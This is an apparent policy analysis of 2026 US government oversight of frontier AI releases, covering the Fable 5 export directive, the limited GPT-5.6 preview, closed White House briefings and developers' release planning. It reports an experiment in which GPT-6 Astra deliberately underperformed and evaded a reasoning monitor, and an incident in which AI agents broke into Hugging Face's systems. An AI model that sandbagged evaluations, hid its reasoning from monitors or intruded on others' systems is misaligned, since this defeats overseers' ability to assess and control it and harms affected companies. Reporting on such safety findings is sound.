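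Anthropic's promises covered much more than one jailbreak. For models that materially advance national security capabilities, it committed to give the government expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued older arrangements. It is not certain that Commerce made the promises a condition, but the letter of 26 June mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in its explanation of the partial relief. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a wider aim than closing a security hole. Early access is optional under the order, but Anthropic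 agreed to expand it while under an export control.

### Whether the directive would survive in court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

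The government's position is strongest on the model's weights, its trained parameters. Someone could copy them, so giving them to a foreign employee looks like a release in the ordinary sense of the regulations. But customers receive only the model's replies, not its weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "facially plausible" but the ban on all foreign access much harder to justify.

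Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat some of the model's answers as the controlled item. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain goods and software, which might include instructions for building a cyberweapon. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the letter imposed a license requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to build. Even on Rozenshtein's theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, since otherwise there would be no reason to block the harmless ones. The legal question then depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

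Commerce's past statements also count against it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

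Commerce could answer that access to a model can be almost as good as possession. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for foreign nationals inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because the deemed-export rule does not concern them.

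The directive's breadth may have been its weakest point. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the directive applied to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds. A directive limited to the weights, or to users in the named countries, would have been much easier to defend legally. Sanctions law would probably not have supported the broader version, because the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

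None of this helped Anthropic much on the evening of 12 June, because a court case takes months and a company that has withdrawn its best product loses customers every day. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, complied with it and negotiated. An export control can therefore change a company's behaviour even if a court would eventually strike it down.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

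OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the directive on Anthropic. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, citing security concerns, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners while officials built the testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

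The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The memo describes a need for government consent, whereas the announcement mentions only telling officials who the partners were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported a version in between, in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. The first group had 20 partners, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Quartz (2026).

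OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, but it objected in its announcement. It did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol did not reach "Cyber Critical", a risk threshold in the company's safety rules. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

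It is hard to say how much the request delayed the general launch, which came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and it had planned about two more weeks of testing by human experts during the preview. Some of the delay might have happened without the request, though perhaps with a larger group of early customers.

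During those 13 days CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light. On the day of the launch, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not specify the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the talks fixed a real weakness.

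The preview closely resembled the trusted-partner stage that the order describes, although the framework did not yet exist. The order's 30-day limit applies to the government's access before that stage, not to the stage itself. No rule in the order would prevent officials who want to hold back a public release from asking a developer to stay longer with its partners.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

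A license is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The June directive imposed a license requirement in this literal sense on one company, for foreign users' access to two models. The wider claim is that all leading developers now need the government's permission in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

After the directive, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote on the institute's website that the government's plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". He worried that companies out of favor with an administration would have to pull their products "late on a Friday afternoon". In August, when the White House declined to publish the framework, he told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer and Neil Chilson argue in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay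 in Out of Control, that companies will slow down their releases if they do not know when or why the government might act. They also point out that all software has flaws that need patching, so a single flaw is a poor reason to withdraw a model.

People with different politics have made similar complaints. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime by deciding what standards models must meet, who could get early access and when the public could use them. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one. A group of senators criticized an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

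The critics disagree about what should replace it. Thierer and Chilson oppose licensing of any kind. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the directive arrived. Thierer and Chilson suspect that Anthropic might see the episode as a partial win, because it set a precedent for the licensing they say the company has wanted all along.

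The best evidence for the licensing claim is Kessler's testimony at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company thinking of ignoring the order's procedure is now aware of this. An official who administers export controls thus publicly linked them to a procedure that the White House calls voluntary. Companies may doubt that he would use these tools, but after June it would be risky to assume he was bluffing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already predicted a milder kind of pressure, in which a voluntary procedure becomes the expected standard of care once enough competitors take part.

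The case against the licensing claim begins with the order itself, which makes participation optional and has no step at which officials refuse a model. Both restrictions also came before the framework was complete, so neither was a refusal under it. Both were short, with OpenAI's general release following within two weeks and Fable 5 returning within three. The directive cannot have punished Anthropic for avoiding review, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch.

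If Commerce can withdraw a model three days after a launch that followed government testing, taking part in a review gives a developer no protection. With a license, Anthropic would at least have known that it could sell the product. There is also some evidence that Anthropic was a special case. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive while the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company. This evidence supports the fear of favoritism better than the idea of a system that covers every developer.

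The term "de facto licensing" captures the government's leverage but makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. An applicant for a license normally knows what to submit, what standard applies and how to appeal. In the summer of 2026 a developer could lawfully release a model without review, but it could not know what would lead Commerce to intervene afterwards. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could reduce this uncertainty without new legislation. Once it had identified the technical features that worried it, BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, so that every developer would see the same rule. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier models, but when a Republican member asked about regulating in advance, he said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

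## What do White House briefings tell companies, and who is left out?

Because there is no published rule, developers learn what the government expects mainly by talking to officials. ONCD, the White House cyber office, hosted most of the known meetings between April and August 2026. The meetings began as requests for information and ended with a reading of the finished framework. Almost everything publicly known about them comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

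### Questions first, then a draft order

The contact began in mid-April, soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross at the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House promised similar conversations with other AI companies.

On 23 April, ONCD emailed technology companies 11 questions and asked for answers by 1 May. Cybersecurity Dive, which obtained the email, found a few of the questions straightforward, such as whether the company used AI to detect attacks. Others were much more intrusive, such as those asking each company to list the systems it could not operate without and describe what would happen if an attacker got into them. The list obtained for Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026)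 was worded differently, so ONCD seems to have sent different questions to different recipients. One question on that list was "What is the most effective role for the government?" Some recipients were confused, and some did not want to disclose their security practices without a clear reason.

About 30 industry representatives, including people from Anthropic and OpenAI, met White House cyber officials on Tuesday 28 April. They went through some of the questions and discussed a possible executive order. Two of Politico's sources said officials asked attendees to sign non-disclosure agreements. ONCD held another meeting that week for technology trade groups, according to Axios. Two industry representatives told Politico that at some of the meetings Cairncross gave a short introduction and then left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, in charge (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading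 the effort*, 2026). Neither Cairncross nor Smith had a background in technology policy. Companies could conclude that officials were worried and that an order might be coming, but that gave them little help in planning a release.

That same week, White House officials described some of the plans under consideration to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). One plan was for a working group of executives and officials to design the oversight process. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that sources at the leading companies said they were cooperating because they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster and hoped to avoid harsher measures.

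On 19 May, ONCD briefed a broader group on the draft order. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight model startup Reflection AI sent representatives, as did cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. Attendees learned that review would be voluntary, that developers would share models up to 90 days before release, and that Trump might sign the order that Thursday.

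Two of those three points were out of date within two weeks. Trump called off the Thursday signing, and the order he signed in June had a 30-day limit. The hosts, Cairncross and Bessent, had no advance notice of the postponement, according to Lawfare. An industry representative called the whole process "a mess".

### Three companies edit the framework

Cairncross kept holding technical meetings in June, after the order was signed. By early July, officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The report said an announcement was possible within a week. On 10 July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described the two sides as still working on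 the framework.

That month the White House also announced a formal group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities to help get them fixed, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A company could belong to the group and still learn nothing about which models the government wants to review.

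ONCD then sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) dates the edits to late July, citing Politico. That was days before the 1 August deadline, so either the changes were small or officials made them quickly.

One of the companies' requests has become public. They asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Developers run these tests constantly, so if each variant of a covered model needed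 its own review, they would have to stop testing or send the government a new version every few days. The request is reasonable, but it allows a model to change after officials have seen it. Other developers and outside researchers might have had views on how much a model may change before it needs another review, but nobody is known to have asked them.

### The meeting of 4 August

ONCD also hosted the meeting where companies saw the finished framework. It invited staff rather than chief executives, and the invitation mentioned "next steps" and an unspecified related event, according to The Information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended the meeting.

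Officials took the companies through the text and told them it would stay private, with a public event to promote it later in August, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites two people who said Trump's advisers had told companies the government would not test open-weight models in this way "for now". The framework reportedly excludes such models outright, but a developer that heard "for now" would be unwise to count on the exclusion for an open model it plans to finish in 2027.

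SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes a blog post in which OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a national framework "with defined criteria, timelines" and a process for deploying models quickly. The companies got a timeline, but the leaks suggest that the criteria stayed vague.

Accounts of the meeting conflict on some basic points. On the morning of 4 August, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details of the framework, although three of them had reportedly just edited a draft. They had probably not yet seen the finished version. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement, which might mean only that nobody objected, since the procedure is voluntary. Campus Technology, however, noted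 that the White House had announced no agreement and no participant had described one.

The number of companies is also uncertain. Forlini reported in Fortune that "a variety of smaller companies" attended, without naming them, and 高 put the total at more than ten. Two days later a source told Nolan, also at Fortune, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. These reports are consistent if there was more than one session, and Axios refers to "meetings." In that case, some of the smaller companies may have visited the White House that day without seeing the framework.

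### What a conversation can and cannot settle

A briefing has advantages over a published rule. Axios reported the day before the meeting that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development would be covered. A developer cannot determine that from a general rule while it is still measuring a model's abilities. An official who knows the classified threshold could at least tell a company with cleared staff whether its next model is likely to be close to it. In a one-to-one conversation, the developer could describe an unreleased product without its competitors finding out. Officials can also correct their advice by phone when a new model or attack makes it obsolete, while amending a formal rule may take an agency a year.

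Some of these advantages do not apply to the 4 August meeting, because a company would be unlikely to discuss its unreleased model in front of Google and Meta. The meeting was better suited to general questions about procedure, which a published document could have answered just as well.

The larger weakness of a briefing is that the government can change its mind afterwards. Amodei had a meeting in April, and Anthropic sent people to the meetings of 28 April and 19 May. The Commerce Department still issued its directive against the company on 12 June, through an official who did not have to consult ONCD. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. If she is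 right, companies have to treat what they hear in briefings as binding, even though officials remain free to change it.

A developer would also struggle to prove in a later dispute that an official had told it a model was exempt, particularly if it had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A news summary can also alter the message. Srivastava's Reuters report on the 19 May briefing, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, said that developers "would be required to notify" the government under a framework it also called voluntary.

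### Public comment and the law on advisory committees

The usual alternative is notice and comment, the procedure the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for most binding federal rules. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, anyone can comment in writing, and the agency must explain its final rule and respond to significant objections. If the framework had gone through this procedure, a small developer could have read the three companies' request about A/B testing and argued against it.

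The agencies probably had no legal duty to ask for public comments. The act exempts general statements of policy and military functions, and a framework that developers can ignore is hard to call a binding rule. But agencies can ask for comments even when the law does not require it. NIST published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, in 2022, took public comments, and issued the final version in January 2023. That framework took about 18 months, while Trump's order allowed 60 days. A short comment period on the unclassified text might still have fit if officials had finished a draft by early July.

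A different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers groups that advise the government. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a committee to obtain advice and the committee includes people from outside the government. The committee's membership must be fairly balanced in the views it represents. The government must give notice of the committee's meetings, normally hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and let people inspect the committee's papers. Officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but they have to give a reason.

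Most of the ONCD meetings probably fall outside the act, which does not cover officials briefing companies on a policy or gatherings where each company gives its own views. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court said an advisory committee generally has an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. A one-off meeting of about 30 people does not fit that description.

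The joint edits come closer to falling under the act. Three companies gave the government collective advice on a particular document, and the three largest closed-model developers are not a balanced group. The government could reply that it consulted them only once, that they had no standing membership, and that they chose to answer together. That reply would probably succeed on the known facts, though more regular meetings with the same three companies would weaken it. The working group that officials considered in the spring would have been much harder to keep outside the act, but Section 3 of the signed order gave the drafting to three departments instead.

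### Who was not in the room

The White House rejected the idea that it was listening only to the largest companies. On 3 August an official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is true of the meetings as a whole, since the 19 May briefing alone included banks and chipmakers. But "industry partners" may not be developers, and being briefed on a framework gives a company less influence than being asked to edit it. No other company is known to have commented on the July draft.

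The government has not published a list of the developers it invited, so it is hard to say which ones were left out. A Cato Institute (2026) commentary complained about the lack of a list, among other things. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, which have all campaigned for open models, attended in August, and Reflection AI attended the May briefing. The open-weight side therefore had some representation, though mostly from very large companies with other businesses to protect. Companies working with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

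Missing the briefing may not have mattered much to a small developer whose models are well behind the frontier, because the framework probably does not apply to it yet. But when such a company is about to catch up, it would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms it has never seen. Industry figures told Semafor that uninvited firms might stay out for this reason, which would defeat the government's purpose.

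Independent researchers had no known part in the meetings. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said there was "no visibility" into who was shaping the framework. In comments republished as AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, she added that outsiders could not judge whether the benchmarks were good. Researchers who find flaws in models for a living might have told officials which tests a developer can easily pass without making its model safer.

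Congress got much of its information from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic met the House Homeland Security Committee in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee's chair was also holding private roundtables with technology executives. In May, a bipartisan group of more than 30 House members wrote to Cairncross urging him to act on AI-powered cyber threats. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask what the standards were and which agencies would apply them. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

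Allied governments were in a similar position. When Axios asked about the framework in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply, so officials may have briefed them privately. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models itself and may not need Washington's results. But it would need to know the American rules to predict whether British banks could get a covered model early, or whether the United States might cut off their access as it did in June.

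### Contact after August

It is unclear whether the public event promised for August ever took place. If it did, it did not bring out the text.

On 29 September, Trump, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of leading technology companies. The guests expected to discuss whether AI needed regulation or whether voluntary measures were enough, according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*. Cairncross also attended, and two days later he told a Washington Post event that cooperation with industry was improving, including on testing models with CAISI.

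He also said he preferred cooperation to direct regulation because once the government enters a field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", which is difficult to reverse. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) quotes him as saying that this would slow innovation. His argument is a reason to avoid binding rules, but it does not explain why voluntary ones should be private.

By early October the White House also had an AI task force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defense agency, was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, despite its formal role under the order. CISA is also the agency that normally deals with the utilities and hospitals that might become trusted partners. As far as is known, none of these autumn contacts included another reading of the framework, so a developer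 that missed the August meeting may have had no other chance to see it.

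## How do developers plan a release without knowing the criteria?

No developer has published its plan for taking a model through the review. But the order and the August leaks make it fairly clear which decisions a developer faces, and law firms began advising clients on them soon after Trump signed the order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, told developers to assess their models' hacking abilities, arrange security clearances and allow for 30 days of government access. Skadden labels the memo as advertising, and it came out before the framework existed, so it shows what lawyers thought developers should prepare for but is only weak evidence of what developers did.

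Waiting for clearer rules would not have helped. Three days before the framework was due, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed as open questions the review process, the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the review was truly voluntary. In mid-October, more than two months after the White House had finished the framework, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers.

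### Guessing where the threshold lies

A developer that cannot see the threshold has to infer it from its own tests and from how officials treated earlier models. OpenAI measures hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules whose top level is called "Critical". In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

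However, a company's own scale is a poor substitute for the government's. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical in OpenAI's tests, but in June the White House still asked OpenAI to limit its release, so official concern began below Critical, at least that month. A cautious developer could assume that any model better at hacking than both GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview is covered. But nearly every new frontier model would soon exceed a threshold fixed at the level of June's best models, so the agencies may well raise it as defenders catch up.

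A developer's own scores are also more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs could bring out abilities that the tests missed. A model might also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags by itself. But a model that scores slightly below its developer's best guess at the threshold may still be capable of exceeding it.

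OpenAI tightened security once it determined that Astra might reach its own Critical threshold, before it had a firm result. The same approach would suit the government's threshold, because some of the preparation takes longer than the testing.

### Asking for a determination

Under the order, a developer can also ask the government whether its model is covered. If it asks early, the answer may not apply to the finished model, but asking late may delay the launch. The best compromise is probably to ask twice, once after the main training run and again when the model is nearly finished, though nobody outside the process knows whether the NSA would answer both times.

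Because the benchmarks are classified, a company may need staff with security clearances just to discuss a result. Levi and colleagues advise developers to obtain or maintain clearances and to decide who will deal with the evaluators. Clearance investigations often take months, so waiting until the model is finished is too late. A large developer with defense contracts will already have cleared employees, but a startup may have none, and may have trouble getting any if its leading researchers are foreign nationals.

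Ropes & Gray raised a different problem for developers based outside the United States. Giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret tests could prompt national security objections in the developer's own country. A French company, for example, might have to choose between offending its own government and launching in the United States without a review.

If the NSA's director finds that a model is not covered, the developer avoids the 30 days but gains little protection, because the Commerce Department did not need the benchmarks to act against Anthropic. The developer would still want the finding in writing, to show later that it had asked.

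### Which version to send

At the August briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to launch. It is still unclear whether developers should remove the safeguards first, as they had often done for CAISI's tests.

How a developer counts refusals can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. The Astra system card includes a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the 80% expert baseline that it uses as an indicative threshold. The higher figure surely overstates what the model knows, and OpenAI presents it as an upper bound. Refusals also make the results of a hacking test hard to interpret.

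A version without safeguards is therefore better for measuring ability. But it would not have helped settle the dispute over Fable 5, which was about whether the safeguards worked. A developer that wants to avoid a repeat would do best to send both versions, so that officials can try to break the safeguards before customers do. This takes more staff time, and it gives the government a model that will help with almost anything, which makes the security terms more important.

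Testers also need a working connection to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's most experienced testers, tested how easily others could monitor Astra. OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model uses tools to work through long tasks. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. If officials ran into similar faults, they could easily lose several of their 30 days, so a developer has good reason to rehearse the setup beforehand.

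### Terms, staff and partners

Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before opting in. Developers have the most bargaining power before they opt in, because once they have handed over the model they can only ask for changes. They would want to settle where officials will hold the model, what officials may use it for and when they will delete any copy. Large companies can probably negotiate some of these terms, but small ones may have to accept whatever standard terms the framework contains.

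Ropes & Gray also gave advice on the clearinghouse, through which companies and the government share information about software flaws. Opponents in a later lawsuit might subpoena what a company shared. A 2015 law protects some sharing of cybersecurity information, so the firm told participants to check that the law covers what they contribute.

The developer also has to plan for the possibility that the leaked limit on employees' access applies to its own staff, as Nolan read it. It can decide in advance which employees cannot do without the model. Engineers who repair the model's safeguards would come first, since officials may report a weakness on day 10 and expect a fix by day 20. Programmers who use the new model only to save time could go back to the old one for a month, though they would work more slowly.

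OpenAI's recent practice suggests that a large developer could work under such a rule. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then encrypted the saved copies of Astra, required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricted its deployment at first. It paused any work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI attributes these steps to its own safety rules and to the incident, so any delay they caused should not be attributed to government review.

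Trusted partners are harder to plan for because the developer no longer seems to control the list. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. According to a repost of a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies and agencies could have the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for releases. Both statements could be true if officials express strong preferences and companies follow them.

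A sensible developer would therefore list more early-access partners than it needs and avoid promising any customer a place by contract. Foreign governments would be a risky choice, because in October Conner still listed sharing models with them as an open question. Ropes & Gray pointed out that the choice also has commercial consequences, because a partner may get the best available model weeks before its competitors. Customers who learn of the list will lobby to be on it.

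### A calendar for one release

Suppose a developer expects to finish a model and its own safety tests on Monday 1 February 2027. It wants partners to have the model for two weeks before it goes on general sale, about as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. The dates then depend on how the developer schedules the government's access.

| Plan | Government access | Partners get the model | Public launch |
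|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 1 February | 15 February |
| Review starts when the model is finished | 1 February to 3 March | 3 March | 17 March |
| Review starts three weeks before the model is finished | 11 January to 10 February | 10 February | 24 February |
| Review starts when the model is finished, and the partner stage lasts 30 days longer | 1 February to 3 March | 3 March | 16 April |

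If the review starts when the model is finished, it delays the public launch by the full 30 days. The launch then comes 44 days after 1 February, but the developer had already planned to spend 14 of those days on a partner stage. Starting the review three weeks earlier cuts the delay to nine days. A company could therefore take part without losing much time, as David Sacks said the 30-day limit would allow.

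The drawback of starting early is that the model is still changing on 11 January, and officials prefer one that is nearly ready. If the developer finds a serious fault on 25 January and retrains the model, officials will have spent two weeks on a version that nobody will use. They might then ask for more time. The developer could refuse, since the order allows at most 30 days, but these officials also help choose its partners.

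A slow determination has a similar effect. If the developer waits for the NSA's answer before giving access and the answer comes on 15 February, partners get the model on 17 March and the public gets it on 31 March.

A longer partner stage could cause the most damage, since the order doesn't limit its length. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that when OpenAI began the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, it could only tell customers to expect wider availability "in the coming weeks". Levi and colleagues advise customers to prepare for delays too. A developer could protect itself by announcing no public date until the partner stage is under way, though its competitors may not wait that long.

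### Keeping a fallback ready

Developers have to plan for the government restricting a model after launch, as it did with Fable 5. A developer can keep the previous model running on enough computers to handle the extra traffic, and write contracts that let it switch customers to that model. It could also build nationality checks in advance, so that a similar directive would not shut out Americans.

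Better safeguards let a developer offer officials an alternative to shutting a model down. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can have it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. The company also tests Astra against jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. If officials reported a new jailbreak, OpenAI could perhaps restrict Astra's responses to high-risk users within hours while it worked on a lasting fix. It is uncertain whether officials would accept this.

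### When submitting a model pays

Taking part in the review makes financial sense when the delay costs less than the risk it removes. Let *D* be the cost of the delay, *R* the cost of a restriction, *p* the chance of a restriction without review, and *s* the chance of one after review. A developer gains by submitting when

*D* < (*p* − *s*) × *R*

To illustrate with invented figures, a large developer might lose $60 million if it launches 30 days late and $1.5 billion if the government restricts the model after launch. A restriction can cost more than a longer delay because it disrupts customers who have already built products on the model, and some of them will not come back. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) four days after the June directive that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. This is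 one analyst's guess, but it suggests that the $1.5 billion figure is not absurd.

Suppose also that the government restricts only models above the threshold, and that review cuts the chance of a restriction for those models from 25% to 5%. If the developer's model is above the threshold, submitting it costs $60 million and saves an average of $300 million (20% of $1.5 billion). If the model is below the threshold, submitting it saves nothing. A developer that knew the threshold would therefore submit only models above it.

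A developer that doesn't know whether its model is above the threshold has to multiply the $300 million by its estimate of the chance that it is. The developer breaks even if that estimate is 20%.

For a small developer with an equally capable model, submitting would cost $10 million. A month's delay accounts for $6 million of that, and the other $4 million pays for lawyers, cleared staff and secure facilities, which the large developer already has. A restriction would cost the small developer $60 million, roughly everything the company is worth. If the model is above the threshold, submitting saves 20% of that $60 million, or $12 million. Submitting therefore breaks even when the probability that the model is above the threshold is 83%.

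| Chance that the model is above the threshold | Large developer's expected saving, at a cost of $60 million | Small developer's expected saving, at a cost of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million: don't submit | $1.2 million: don't submit |
| 30% | $90 million: submit | $3.6 million: don't submit |
| 60% | $180 million: submit | $7.2 million: don't submit |
| 90% | $270 million: submit | $10.8 million: submit |

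When a model has a 30% chance of being above the threshold, the large developer submits it for review. Seven out of ten such models are below the threshold, so the developer delays them unnecessarily, and the NSA's testers spend time on models they did not need to see. The developer accepts this to avoid the risk of releasing the other three without a review. The small developer releases the same model without a review and accepts the 30% risk that it needed one.

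Uncertainty could also stop the small developer from releasing the model. At a 30% probability, its expected loss from a restriction is $4.5 million without review. Review would cut that loss to $0.9 million but cost $10 million. If the company expected to earn only $4 million from the model, it would lose money on average with or without review.

The difference between the two developers depends heavily on the $4 million of fixed costs. Without those costs, the small developer would break even at 50%. The government could reduce the difference by lending small companies cleared staff or secure facilities, without revealing anything about the threshold.

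A quick determination would help both developers. If the large one could find out in advance whether its model was covered, it would accept the delay only for a covered model. With a 30% chance of coverage, its expected cost of delay would fall from $60 million to $18 million, and it would be just as safe from a restriction. Prompt and reliable answers could prevent most unnecessary submissions even if the threshold stayed secret. A developer that doubts the answer will come in time, or will still apply at launch, would have to return to submitting everything.

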